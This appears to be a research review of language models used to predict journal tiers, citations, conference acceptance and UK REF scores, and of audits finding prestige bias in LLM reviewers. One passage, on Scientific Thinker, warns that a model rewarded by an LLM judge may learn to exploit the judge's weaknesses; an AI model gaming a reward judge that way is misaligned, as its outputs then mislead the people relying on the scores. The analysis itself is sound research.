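The invented evaluator scores higher. It is an idealisation, because some lower-tier journals publish on almost anything, but it shows that a score near 70% doesn't require any judgment of quality.

The trained model's mistakes also suggest that it recognises specialist subjects rather than quality. A model that placed pitches on a scale of quality should often confuse "fair" with "limited", which are adjacent tiers, but this one almost never did. It was right 37 of the 38 times it chose "fair" and 40 of the 44 times it chose "limited". Of the ten "limited" pitches it got wrong, it can have rated at most one "fair", so it placed at least nine in the top two tiers. A model that recognises specialist subjects would make this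 kind of mistake whenever a pitch from a specialist journal looked like general economics.

The top two tiers are a better test of quality, since the leading general journals and the leading field journals publish on many of the same subjects. The model put 62 of 100 pitches from these tiers in the right one. It placed at most five below the top two, so when it chose between the top two, it was right 62% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The signal is real but modest, and some of it may reflect subject or style.

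McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, show that such features can predict journal rank in another field. They ran summaries of computer-science papers through two small language models and extracted internal features, each corresponding roughly to one recognisable concept. Simple decision trees using a few of these features distinguished journals in the top quarter of a prestige ranking from those in the bottom quarter about 75% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The useful features concerned research methods, whether the paper was a review, fashionable fields and technologies, and jargon. Rigorous methods are a much better reason to think well of a paper than a fashionable technology is. The researchers could not interpret every feature, and the evaluators in the social sciences may use different ones.

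Other evidence counts against the objection. In psychology, the *Journal of Environmental Psychology* is two tiers above *Ecopsychology*, which covers similar subjects. In management, *Personnel Psychology* is in the second tier and the *Journal of Personnel Psychology* in the fourth. Management journals compete for many of the same articles, yet the fine-tuned models still scored more than twice as high as chance. The models therefore probably learned more than subject, though subject may explain much of the difference between their scores of 59% in management and 85% in psychology. Gong and colleagues attribute that difference to psychology's more standardised publishing conventions, but they have not measured this.

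### Why scores near chance do not answer the objection

The team replies that untrained models score near chance. It argues that if surface cues revealed the tiers, these models would have used them, especially since their pretraining data probably included a lot about which journals are prestigious.

But an untrained model has no information about how the cues map onto the tiers. A pitch that is obviously about farming doesn't reveal that this team put *Agricultural Economics* in the bottom tier, and the instructions were about the idea's scholarly contribution and named no journals. A few dozen labelled examples would be enough to teach the connection. The reply therefore rules out cues that work without training, but not a link between topic and tier learned during training.

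The team tried a prompt that named well-known lists of management journals. The general models then worked through the lists and matched each pitch to a type of journal by its style and topic, so they could use at least some cues to the journal. This prompt did not close the gap with the fine-tuned models, which counts in the team's favour. But the lists don't show where each subject falls in the rankings, and management is the field where subject should help least.

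Scores near chance also understate how well the untrained models can tell better ideas from worse ones, because a model that puts nearly everything in one tier will score badly even if it can tell them apart. Six of the eleven general models never rated a management pitch "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. In five fields the untrained Qwen3-4B scored exactly 25.0%, the score it would get by giving every pitch the same answer.

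When the team showed models two management pitches from different tiers and asked them to choose, the results looked quite different.

| Model | Picked the pitch from the higher tier |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on management | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 76.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. Fine-tuning added only 8 points here, so a large part of its benefit in the four-tier test probably came from learning where the field sets the boundaries between tiers. General models that never trained on these tiers still agree with their order about three times in four, which partly supports the team's case because it suggests the order reflects something the models rate as merit. But these models may also have learned the same associations between subject and prestige from their training data.

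Two simple experiments would help settle the matter. The team could leave whole journals out of training and test the model on their articles, and it could compare pitches on the same subject from different tiers. The supplement mentions sensitivity checks that exclude the review journals and the journals from other fields, but it doesn't give the results. It also doesn't report any test within a field on journals missing from the training data.

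### What the experts got wrong

The experts' 41.6% would mean that editors are poor judges of ideas only if a journal's tier were the same thing as quality. Otherwise, it means only that the editors were worse at predicting which tier of journal had published an article. The survey asked them to judge how good the idea was, not to predict the tier.

The comparison also favoured the models, which had learned from 4,479 labelled pitches, whereas each editor rated eight pitches without ever seeing a correct answer. The majority vote on a typical pitch combined only about three ratings. The editors also set different thresholds for the tiers, so they rarely chose the same tier for a pitch even though they agreed moderately on which pitches were better. Requiring an exact match penalises an editor who ranks pitches correctly but is stricter than the journals.

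One of the supplementary tables compares the editors with the two-model average pitch by pitch.

| | Editors right | Editors wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models right | 24 | 32 |
| Models wrong | 13 | 20 |

If the editors' and models' successes were unrelated, both would be right on about 23 pitches, and they were both right on 24. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models complement each other, so combining them would be useful. We would also expect this result if the models were recognising journals while the editors were judging ideas. If both were judging quality, the obvious cases should have been easier for both, and their successes should have overlapped more. But with only 89 pitches and such noisy votes, a moderate connection could have gone undetected.

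### Using the evaluator as a yardstick

Ning Li, a member of the team (not the Li who studied grant panels), has already used the economics evaluator to measure quality. In *Merit or networks?*, Li (2026) scored 6,208 working papers issued by the US National Bureau of Economic Research between 2010 and 2015, and asked how much authors' connections mattered when the quality of the idea was held fixed. Among papers the evaluator rated "fair", 1.9% of those by unconnected authors reached one of the five top journals, compared with 14.1% of those by highly connected authors.

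Li treats most of that gap as favouritism, though it could also reflect merits that the evaluator misses. The evaluator learned from the decisions under study, and Li acknowledges that this makes its use partly circular. If editors favour the subjects and phrasing of well-connected economists, the evaluator will have learned to score those features highly. Holding its score fixed then hides part of the favouritism Li is trying to measure.

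The scores are consistent with that worry but don't confirm it. Papers by highly connected authors scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher than papers by unconnected authors, even though the evaluator saw no names. Li concludes that connected authors write better papers, but an evaluator that had learned to recognise their style would produce the same gap. The size of the gap is also puzzling, because the correlation between score and the index of connections across all papers was only 0.06.

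To reduce the circularity, Li also had a general model rate the same pitches without training on journal tiers. Its scores correlated with the evaluator's at 0.44. The evaluator's scores also correlated at 0.36 with separate ratings of how well the full papers were carried out. If the evaluator's scores reflected only subject, they should not agree this well with either set of ratings, unless those ratings favour the same subjects. The evaluator has therefore probably learned something about quality, along with whatever else predicts the tier.

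### Matched pairs of papers

Tong and colleagues use citations and control for subject more directly. They collected 2.1 million papers from a public preprint archive and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. In each pair, one paper had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

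Their model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and predicts which paper has more citations. They trained it by reinforcement learning. For each pair, the model writes out its reasoning to an answer several times, and the training makes it more likely to repeat the reasoning that led to a correct answer.

The largest version built on a Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7% of 1,000 new pairs, up from 69.7% before training. A pair counted as right only if the model chose correctly with the papers in either order, so a model guessing independently each time would score 25%. The test pairs were easier than the training pairs because their citation counts were further apart, differing by at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count.

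In this test, a general model does almost as well as Scientific Judge without any special training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%, judging 11 fewer pairs in 1,000 correctly than Scientific Judge, and it did better in computer science. In an earlier version of the work, Tong and colleagues reported that Scientific Judge led the best general model they tried by about five points, although the test was not identical. General models probably look so much stronger here than in the tier test because they compare two papers and are asked directly for the recorded outcome, so they don't have to guess where a committee of experts drew the lines between tiers.

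But *TastyBench*, an early-stage project on whether AI can choose promising research, found that leading general models were quite bad at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations. Its researchers also suspect that citations are a flawed measure of taste. Results in this area depend on which papers the test compares and how much they differ.

Scientific Judge's training carries over to new material. The model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training period. Training only on computer science raised accuracy in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%. On pairs of ICLR submissions, the citation-trained model picked the one with the better reviews 88.5% of the time, compared with 76.8% before training.

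The ICLR result is the most interesting, because reviewers give their scores before most citations exist. But the test is easy, because Tong and colleagues kept only papers in the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings, and only those whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed with each other. The typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Telling such papers apart is useful, but the hard decisions at a conference are about the papers in between. Reviewers and later readers may also favor the same topics or prominent groups.

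### What the controlled comparisons hold fixed

To check whether the model was relying on authors or topics, Tong and colleagues built two smaller tests.

| Test | Pairs | Same within each pair | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and institution | 541 | One computer-science professor, the quarter of publication, the subfield | The other authors, the exact topic, the journal or conference |
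| Topic | 245 | Subfield, year, and roughly the topic, as measured by the similarity of the texts | Authors, institutions, the journal or conference |

Training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points in both tests, for both model sizes examined, so the improvement can't come entirely from recognising a famous professor or a popular subfield. The same two models gained 13 and 19 points on the main test. Some of that larger gain may have come from the factors these two tests hold fixed, although they also differ from the main test in other ways.

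The author test only partly controls for authorship. Both papers in a pair share one professor, but one might have co-authors from a well-known company laboratory and the other only a student. The test also covers only computer scientists at universities in one ranking, so it leaves out most differences in standing between institutions. The topic test allows completely different authors. Neither test compares papers with the same authors and closely matched topics.

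Holding standing fixed shows that the model has learned something besides standing, but it can't show how much the model relies on standing when it varies. In the invented example at the start of this report, the evaluator that had learned both quality and favouritism would pass such a test easily, because it would judge papers from equally famous groups by quality alone. Tong and colleagues accept that their controls cannot remove every bias in citations. To measure the bias itself, someone would have to change the cues to the authors' standing while keeping the paper's content the same.

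### Journal rank or citations

Gong and colleagues use journal decisions as labels because, in their view, a decision records the judgment itself. They object that citations take years to accumulate, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and aren't available to reviewers deciding on a paper. Tong and colleagues use citations because they see them as a whole community's judgment over a long period, and because they can collect them for hundreds of thousands of papers without paying anyone to rate the papers.

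| | Journal tier | Citation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| What the label describes | The journal | The two papers |
| Whose judgment it reflects | Editors, reviewers and the experts who ranked the journals | Everyone who later cited the papers |
| When it becomes available | On publication | Usually years later |
| Comparison limited to similar subjects | No | Yes, within subfields |

Standing and personal ties can affect acceptances as well as citations, so the complaint about networks applies to both labels. Journal tiers have the added problem of giving thousands of articles of different quality the same label.

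The matched pairs seem the better design for training an evaluator, because they remove much of the advantage of recognising a paper's subject. A team could do the same with journals by pairing articles on the same question from different tiers. A journal's tier is known on publication, and the pairing would give some protection against a model that judges papers by topic.

Both teams assume that a field has one taste to learn. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat citations and publication records as averages over a population and study how individuals differ. They asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare 15 pairs of proposed projects each. Some researchers had opposite preferences about the same pair, particularly when each project was stronger on a different criterion. For example, one person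 might favour a new concept while another wants something widely applicable. Seven people is a very small sample, but the finding fits the weak agreement among the management editors. Even if a record were free of favouritism, a model trained on it would learn the average of such preferences, and its scores would be unhelpful to people with less common priorities.

### A judge as a source of reward

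An evaluator can also shape new research. Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. The second model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several possible follow-ups, each as a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea earns a reward equal to its share of wins:

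reward = comparisons won ÷ number of rival ideas

When four ideas are compared, one that beats all three others scores 1, and one that beats only one scores about 0.33. Training then makes the model more likely to produce ideas like the higher-scoring ones. This method only requires comparing ideas in pairs, which is much easier than rating each idea in absolute terms.

After the larger version was trained on 4,000 papers, its ideas beat those it produced before this training 81.5% of the time. Three general models decided the winners by majority vote. Its average win rate against those three models' ideas rose from 30.3% to 54.2%.

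Most of the improvement came without training the judge on citations. When Tong and colleagues used an untrained model as the judge, the resulting ideas won 73.0% of the time, 23 points above the 50% expected from equal models. Training the judge on citations added another 8.5 points. On papers from later in the year, it added 12.5 points, raising the win rate from 70.5% to 83.0%.

The test also closely resembles the training, because the judge that gave the rewards and the models that decided the final contests all predicted which of two papers would have more citations. The results therefore show that Scientific Thinker learned to write titles and abstracts that language models predict will be cited. The three-model panel was right on 84.4% of pairs of real papers, but those papers were not written to win its vote. A model trained to score well with a judge may produce ideas that exploit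 the judge's weaknesses, and the judge's accuracy on ordinary papers would not reveal this.

A judge's shortcut is more serious when its scores are used to reward a model than when they are used to rank papers. If a judge slightly overrates abstracts that mention a fashionable technology, it will misplace a few existing papers in a ranking, but a model it rewards over thousands of rounds can learn to mention that technology in every proposal. A preference for the style of well-funded groups could similarly lead the model to propose large experiments that few laboratories could afford. Tong and colleagues did not carry out any of the ideas, but they suggest carrying out some of them as a next step.

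## Models trained on accept and reject decisions

A conference judges each paper individually, so a model trained on a single conference's decisions can't score well just by working out what kind of journal published an article, as a model trained on journal tiers could. It may still find other shortcuts. Konan and colleagues looked hard for shortcuts before training their model, PaperScorer, on conference decisions, which makes it a useful case.

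### How PaperScorer scores a paper

Konan and colleagues built two sets of papers, each half accepted and half rejected. Conferences reject most submissions, so a model that rejected every paper could look accurate on an ordinary sample, but it would score 50% on a balanced one.

The first set has 24,888 submissions to ICLR between 2020 and 2026, excluding 2024. ICLR publishes its rejected papers too, so the labels are reliable. The second has 83,656 papers from arXiv, a public archive of preprints, which keeps no record of rejections. The researchers looked for papers that used a conference's official template and then searched that conference's proceedings for the title. They counted a paper as accepted if they found it and as an "implied reject" if they didn't. Some implied rejects may never have been submitted.

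They removed names, affiliations, acknowledgements, links to code and page headers from both sets, along with everything from the reference list onwards. They then made two versions of each paper, one in plain text without figures and one as page images with the same identifying parts whited out.

A language model works by giving a probability to each possible next word. After reading a paper, PaperScorer gives one to "Accept" and one to "Reject", and its score is

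score = P(Accept) ÷ (P(Accept) + P(Reject))

If the two probabilities are 0.54 and 0.36, the score is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.36), or 0.60, and the model predicts acceptance because the score is above one half.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on ICLR | Accuracy on arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer, page images | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| PaperScorer, text only | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Best general model tested | 65.6% | 68.5% |
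| Simple statistical model of countable features | 61.1% | 62.5% |

The general models were not trained on decisions, though the researchers used a small sample of papers to adjust the models' cut-offs. Using page images instead of text raised scores by 2 to 3 points, more than chance would explain. A model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as one with 7 billion, but training on more papers clearly improved results.

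These figures look less impressive at a conference's real acceptance rate. At ICLR's rate of about 31%, PaperScorer is right 82% of the time when it predicts rejection, but only 47% of the time when it predicts acceptance.

### Where the predictions work

PaperScorer is most accurate on the papers that reviewers rated highest and lowest. In the middle of the range, it and every other model in the comparison are close to chance. The experiments on human reviewers suggest that names matter most for these borderline papers, and a model could learn a small bias toward prestigious institutions while its accuracy stayed close to chance. Suppose half of the borderline papers come from prestigious institutions and have a 51.5% chance of acceptance, while the rest have a 48.5% chance. This 3-point gap is about what Ibrahim and colleagues found at ICLR 2026. A model that used only prestige would then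 be right 51.5% of the time.

Much of what PaperScorer learned is also specific to its source. The version trained on ICLR scored 64.2% on the arXiv papers, and the version trained on arXiv scored 60.7% on ICLR. Each recognised only about half of the other source's accepted papers, and moving the cut-off did not help. The labels are probably not the cause, because the ICLR version scored 73.9% on the arXiv papers that used ICLR's template, though there were only 105 of them. Conferences seem to differ in what they reward.

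It also changes over time. A version trained on decisions up to 2025 scored 68.1% on papers from 2025 and 62.6% on those from 2026. General standards of good research can't have changed that much in a year. Fashions might have, but 2026 was also unusual because ICLR cut short the exchange between authors and reviewers, and the ratings of accepted and rejected papers were closer together than in any other year of the data.

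### Datasets that give away the answer

According to *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026), acceptance prediction became a standard task after the public dataset PeerRead was released in 2018, and most later work tried to raise accuracy. Higher accuracy means little if the data accidentally contain the answer, a problem known as leakage.

Konan and colleagues checked for six signs of it, such as visible author names, in their own set of ICLR papers and in data from two earlier AI reviewing systems, the AI Scientist and DeepReview. The table gives the share of accepted papers with each sign, then the share of rejected papers.

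| Sign in the paper | AI Scientist, 2022 papers | DeepReview, 2024 papers | PaperScorer's ICLR papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author names shown | 100% / 0.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Acknowledgements section | 74.5% / 2.8% | 16.4% / 2.8% | 0.9% / 1.7% |
| Traces of the authors' source files | 0% / 0% | 78.7% / 41.2% | about 0% / 0% |

The AI Scientist data combined the published versions of accepted papers with the anonymous submissions of rejected ones. A program that predicted acceptance whenever it found any author's name, and ignored the rest of the text, would be right 99.7% of the time on a balanced sample of these papers.

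The DeepReview data have a subtler fault. Source files are the code from which authors typeset a paper, and traces of it survived more often in accepted papers. The rule "accept if there are traces of source code" would be right for 78.7% of accepted papers and 58.8% of rejected ones. On a balanced sample that averages 69%, slightly better than PaperScorer's result on ICLR. Holding papers back for testing wouldn't expose the rule, because the held-out papers have the same fault. (These calculations show what a model could do with the data, not what any model trained on them did.)

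Removing the obvious signs of acceptance from a paper may not be enough to hide the decision from a model. For accepted ICLR 2024 papers, only the final versions were available. Konan and colleagues deleted the names and whited out the same areas of the page images, but the image model still did suspiciously well on that year. The final versions had a different layout, so the introduction began at a different height on the page. The researchers excluded the whole year.

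Memory of the decisions doesn't seem to explain the score of GPT-5.5, a general model. It reported recalling the outcome for many of the papers, more often for those published before its training ended, but it was no more accurate on the papers it recognised than on the others.

The six signs don't cover one possible leak. The ICLR papers are the last versions from before the final decision, and authors may have revised them after seeing the reviews, sometimes in coloured text. Authors work harder when they expect to succeed. In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave some authors two sets of reviews for the same paper, and in 50 cases the authors replied only to the set with the higher scores. Heavy revision may therefore indicate that a paper's reviews were fairly favourable.

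The arXiv set deserves more suspicion. Its accepted papers are often versions uploaded after review, and its rejection labels are guesses. Errors in the labels should make prediction harder, yet PaperScorer scored 9 points higher there than on ICLR. On papers in the AAAI conference template, it was right nearly 90% of the time, while the two strongest general models were close to chance. Accepted and rejected AAAI papers were equally long, so length doesn't explain this. PaperScorer may have learned AAAI reviewers' preferences unusually well, but an unnoticed leak of the labels would produce the same pattern.

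### The limit set by chance

No model could predict every decision from the paper alone, because some decisions depend on which reviewers the paper gets. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, two independent committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%), and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it was more than five times as large, and got a similar result, with the committees disagreeing on 23% of papers.

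The 2021 organisers asked the senior reviewers of disputed papers why the decisions had differed. In 48% of the answers, the reviewers said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The committees agreed least about the top papers. One picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

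An invented example shows how such figures limit accuracy. Suppose any committee would reject 534 of 1,000 papers, and each of the other 466 has a 56% chance of acceptance. A committee will accept about 260 papers, and two committees will disagree on about 230. The best possible predictor can identify which group a paper belongs to, but not which of the 466 a committee will accept. It predicts acceptance for all 466, so it correctly classifies every accepted paper and about 534 of the 740 rejected ones, or 72%. Its accuracy on a balanced test is the average of 100% and 72%, or 86%.

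Konan and colleagues started from the same two figures, an acceptance rate of 26% and a disagreement rate of 23%. They assumed that papers' chances of acceptance follow a beta distribution, spread smoothly between 0 and 1 with many near zero and fewer at each higher level. That gives a ceiling of 80.2% on balanced data, or 83.3% at the conference's real acceptance rate.

The difference between 80% and 86% comes entirely from the assumed spread, since both versions fit the experiment equally well. The calculation also uses 26%, roughly the acceptance rate of the whole conference, but the committees accepted only 22.7% of the papers in the experiment. With 22.7%, the same method gives a ceiling of about 79%. The calculation also assumes that other conferences, in other years, are as erratic as NeurIPS was in 2021. Konan and colleagues sensibly treat 80.2% as a rough reference point rather than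 a hard limit.

### Why the ceiling says nothing about quality

The ceiling depends on each paper's chance of acceptance, whatever the reason for it. In the invented example, the 466 contenders could be the best papers, or they could be the ones written in the style of well-funded laboratories, if every committee liked that style. In either case, the committees would disagree equally often, the ceiling would be 86%, and a model that had learned to spot the contenders would reach it.

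Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the 2014 experiment, make a related point about it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. If both committees had accepted papers based on their number of references, the decisions would have been perfectly consistent and still wrong. Cortes and Lawrence also see some value in inconsistency, since errors that vary between committees don't always hurt the same kind of paper.

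Cortes and Lawrence's analysis of reviewers' scores has the same difficulty. They split each score into three parts: one shared by all the paper's reviewers, one for the reviewer's general generosity, and one for that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The shared part and the personal part were about equally large. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part objective quality, but it would also include any prejudice common to all reviewers. A model can learn the shared part best, since personal opinions mostly cancel out.

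They then looked up the papers' citation counts seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak (0.22). Citations are a flawed measure, but these results give no reason to assume that what reviewers agree on is quality.

PaperScorer's 68.3% on ICLR is about 12 points below the estimated ceiling. The gap could come from differences in quality that the model fails to detect, such as an error in a proof. It could also come from favouritism that leaves no trace in the paper, such as when a reviewer recognises a preprint. A better model would close more of the gap, but its higher score wouldn't show which of the two it had learned.

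### What can still carry status

Even with the names removed, a paper contains signs of what its authors could afford. Konan and colleagues tested several features that might depend on money and experience, mainly to learn what predicts acceptance rather than to measure status bias.

| Feature | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Word count in the simple statistical model | Strongest single predictor of acceptance |
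| Figures | References to figures per page, in the same model | More references, more acceptances |
| Layout | Ten pages shrunk into one image | Accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 66.1% |
| Wording | Edits to single sections, with all numerical results unchanged | Score rose by about 4 to 6 points |
| Computation | Mentions of chips and training settings | Slight association with rejection |
| Authors' institution | None | – |

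The simple statistical model uses only a few dozen counts, such as the number of words, the length of sentences and the number of references to an appendix, and no information about a paper's ideas. It still beats chance on ICLR by 11 points, compared with 18 for PaperScorer. Length, like good figures, may reflect either thorough work or a well-staffed laboratory. Adding the counts to PaperScorer's input did not improve its best version, which suggests that it already picks up most of the information they contain, though it does not necessarily rely on the counts themselves.

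In the layout test, shrinking the pages made most of the text unreadable. The underlying model could copy out about 80% of the words from full-size pages but only about 30% from the combined image. Konan and colleagues suspect that PaperScorer partly judges a paper's overall look. They can't confirm this, because some of the text remained readable and no test changed only the appearance.

The wording test comes closest to an experiment on the effect of polished writing. The researchers chose 30 accepted papers with low marks for presentation and borderline scores from the text version of PaperScorer, and had a coding agent rewrite one section at a time. Some kinds of edit lowered the score, but the typical gain was enough to move a paper from just below the cut-off to just above it. The results hadn't changed, so better writing alone can change the prediction. This favours authors who have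 experienced colleagues, fluent English or a good AI editor.

The test of computation gives almost no evidence about whether the model favours experiments that use a lot of computation. It checks whether a paper contains terms such as "GPU", "batch size" and "training time", which a paper that used one chip can mention as easily as a paper that used a thousand.

Nor did Konan and colleagues compare scores by institution. Part of that check would be easy, because the final versions of accepted papers name their authors. If accepted papers from famous institutions scored higher than others with the same reviewer ratings, the model would be responding to something that goes with standing and that the ratings don't reflect. (Whether a model can identify the authors themselves from the text is a separate question.)

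### Predicting scores for British research

One large study did compare institutions. The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) grades university departments' work every few years, and the grades decide how much public research money each university gets. According to *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025), the 2021 exercise will direct about £14 billion. More than a thousand experts scored individual articles from one to four stars.

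*Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could predict the provisional scores of 148,977 articles, which the funding bodies supplied. The models predated today's language models and used up to 1,000 facts about each article. These included signs of status, such as the journal's name, citations and the authors' track record, along with words from the title and abstract. In the eight most predictable fields, mostly in medicine and the physical sciences, the models predicted the score correctly 65–72% of the time, when one and two stars were treated as a single score. In the arts and humanities they were barely more accurate than guessing.

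The words helped predict scores mainly by revealing the journal. "We" appeared in over 72% of four-star articles but under 44% of those with one or two stars, because prestigious journals prefer that style. In medicine, the word "funding" in an abstract predicted a high score, at least partly because the *Lancet* journals print funding details there. Yet the REF told its experts to ignore journals' citation rates, and two articles from the same journal got the same score only 49% of the time.

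Replacing the experts' scores with predictions would have helped smaller institutions and lower-scoring departments, although one might expect models with such inputs to favour large, famous universities. Some small departments' overall results would have changed by up to 8%. The models had no consistent effect on women or early-career researchers.

This does not show that the experts had favoured big universities. Thelwall and colleagues point out that a wrong prediction for a four-star article can only lower its score. Suppose two departments have 100 articles each, with 90 four-star articles in one and 10 in the other, and all the rest are three-star. If a model gets 30% of articles wrong in both departments, the first drops to 66 predicted four-star articles and the second rises to 34. The weaker department gains even though the error rate is the same for both, and this effect could hide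 a real bias towards famous universities. They add that a shift of any size could mean either that the model had introduced a bias or that it had corrected one in the experts' scores. They advise against using the predictions for scoring decisions and propose pilot tests instead.

Later work on the REF mostly uses prompted language models. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) describes giving the models the official instructions for assessors, almost word for word, along with an article's title and abstract. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* reports that ChatGPT agreed with experts better without the full text. If so, the agreement can't depend much on checking methods or evidence that appear only in the full article.

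The REF doesn't publish scores for individual articles, so these studies usually compare a model's scores with the average for the department that submitted the article. This is a poor test for status bias, because a model that gave high marks to every article from leading departments, regardless of quality, would do well on it. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) cites tests in which ChatGPT could rarely identify an article's department, or even its journal, from the title and abstract. ChatGPT is therefore unlikely to be scoring articles directly by reputation, but it could still respond to topics or phrasing more common in leading departments.

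Departments also submit statements about their research environment. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini, an older and smaller model, to score these statements. Its scores correlated with the experts' at above 0.7 in 14 of 34 fields and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. A department's resources are arguably part of what the experts were supposed to judge, so a model that gives higher scores for signs of wealth may be scoring correctly. Kousha and Thelwall still doubt that anyone would consider the agreement close enough to let a model do the scoring alone.

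## Audits that change the author and keep the paper

In a name-swap audit, an auditor changes the stated author of a paper and leaves the rest unchanged. If an evaluator then gives the paper a different score, the difference can't come from the work. Trials with human reviewers need many people, because someone who has read one version can't read the other as if for the first time. The same language model can score both versions, because it starts each new session with no memory of the last one.

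The auditor removes the real authors' names from a paper and makes copies that differ only in the author line, such as one naming an author at Harvard, one naming an author at a little-known college and one with no author at all. The model scores each copy in a separate session with identical instructions. Because its answers can vary from run to run, the auditor often repeats the scoring dozens of times and compares the average scores. Averaging the differences over many papers gives the effect of the stated identity on that model, with those instructions. The anonymous copy helps show whether a gap comes from a bonus for famous authors or a penalty for obscure ones.

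### Prestige effects in older models

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. They took ten recent articles from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal, and attributed each to 40 invented authors at four universities. These were Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious public universities in the same states. The model read every combination 50 times for each of five tasks, which included scoring the paper and deciding whether to reject it, first as an editor and then as a reviewer.

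Papers from the less prestigious universities got quality scores about 1.0% lower when the model acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and it remained significant in all three after a correction for the chance differences that running many tests can produce. The effect on rejection was weaker and barely significant. The model recommended rejecting 7.2% of papers from the less prestigious universities, compared with a base rate of 6.7%. The only robust effect on rejection involved gender. Women's rejection rate relative to men's was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at the prestigious ones.

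Naming an author made more difference than the choice of university. The model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when the paper had a named author, so even an author from a less prestigious university seems to have done better than an anonymous one. However, the model gave only 500 anonymous responses per task, so the difference amounts to eight or nine reviews. With human reviewers, Inoua's little-known name had done worse than no name.

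The choice of papers also limited what the audit could find, because all ten had already passed peer review at a selective journal. The editor's rejection rate was almost exactly 10% with or without names. This suggests that the model rejected one of the ten papers nearly every time and the others almost never. Changing the author will rarely change a decision that isn't close. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on weaker, unpublished work.

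Audits of economics papers found similar results. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 30 papers under different names and affiliations. Papers attributed to prominent economists, men or authors at elite institutions scored about 2–3% higher than the same papers with no author named. In a larger version of the study, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 330 papers from 110 journals. Three of the four rated papers higher when they were attributed to top male economists and elite institutions than when they were anonymous.

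### Ratings below the surface

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) had nine mostly small models rate versions of 252 ICLR submissions attributed to eight highly ranked universities or eight weaker ones. All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities, though in most comparisons both versions of a paper got the same rating.

To find differences hidden by tied ratings, Macharla Vasu and colleagues used the probabilities that a model gives to each possible rating. Suppose a model gives a 55% probability to a rating of 6 and 45% to a 7 when the author is at a weak university, but 51% and 49% when the author is at a strong one. The model answers "6" both times, but the average weighted by probability rises from 6.45 to 6.49. Such averages are called token-level ratings, after the tokens, or pieces of text, that make up a model's output.

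When one model, Ministral 8B, rated papers that ICLR had accepted, the strong university won 4.3% of comparisons on stated ratings and 68.6% on token-level ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues see this as a hidden bias that later fairness training may have masked but not removed. Rounding to whole numbers could also produce the jump, because a difference of 0.01 counts as a win at the token level but usually rounds to a tie. Leaving out the ties makes the two kinds of rating easier to compare.

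| Model | Ties, stated ratings | Strong university's share of the rest | Ties, token-level ratings | Strong university's share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 94% | 74% | 5% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 81% | 72% | 5% | 69% |
| QwQ 32B | 68% | 70% | 21% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97% | 61% | 16% | 67% |

When the ratings aren't tied, the strong university wins about the same share of comparisons on both measures. The token-level ratings therefore show that the preference affects many more papers than the stated ratings suggest, but not that it is more lopsided. A win rate also doesn't show how large the differences in ratings are.

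Whether this matters depends on how people use the scores. A preference too small to change a whole-number rating does no harm if an editor sees only that rating. But PaperScorer's score comes directly from a model's probabilities, and if a conference ranked papers by a score like that, tiny differences could change their order.

Adding an author could also change a model's verdict. QwQ 32B changed 21.4% of its rejections to acceptances when the added author was from a highly ranked university, and 17.5% when the author was from a weaker one. Most of these reversals came from adding an author of any kind, and only about 4 percentage points came from the university's rank. Rank had a similar effect on acceptances, 3.2% of which became rejections with a strong university and 7.9% with a weak one.

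Even those differences may not reflect prestige alone. An earlier version, *Justice in Judgment* (2025), explains that the invented authors had names typical of their university's country, such as American names at MIT and Zimbabwean names at Midlands State University. Swapping the university therefore often changed the author's country and apparent ethnicity too. Howell and colleagues avoided this by choosing pairs of universities in the same state and combining every name with every university.

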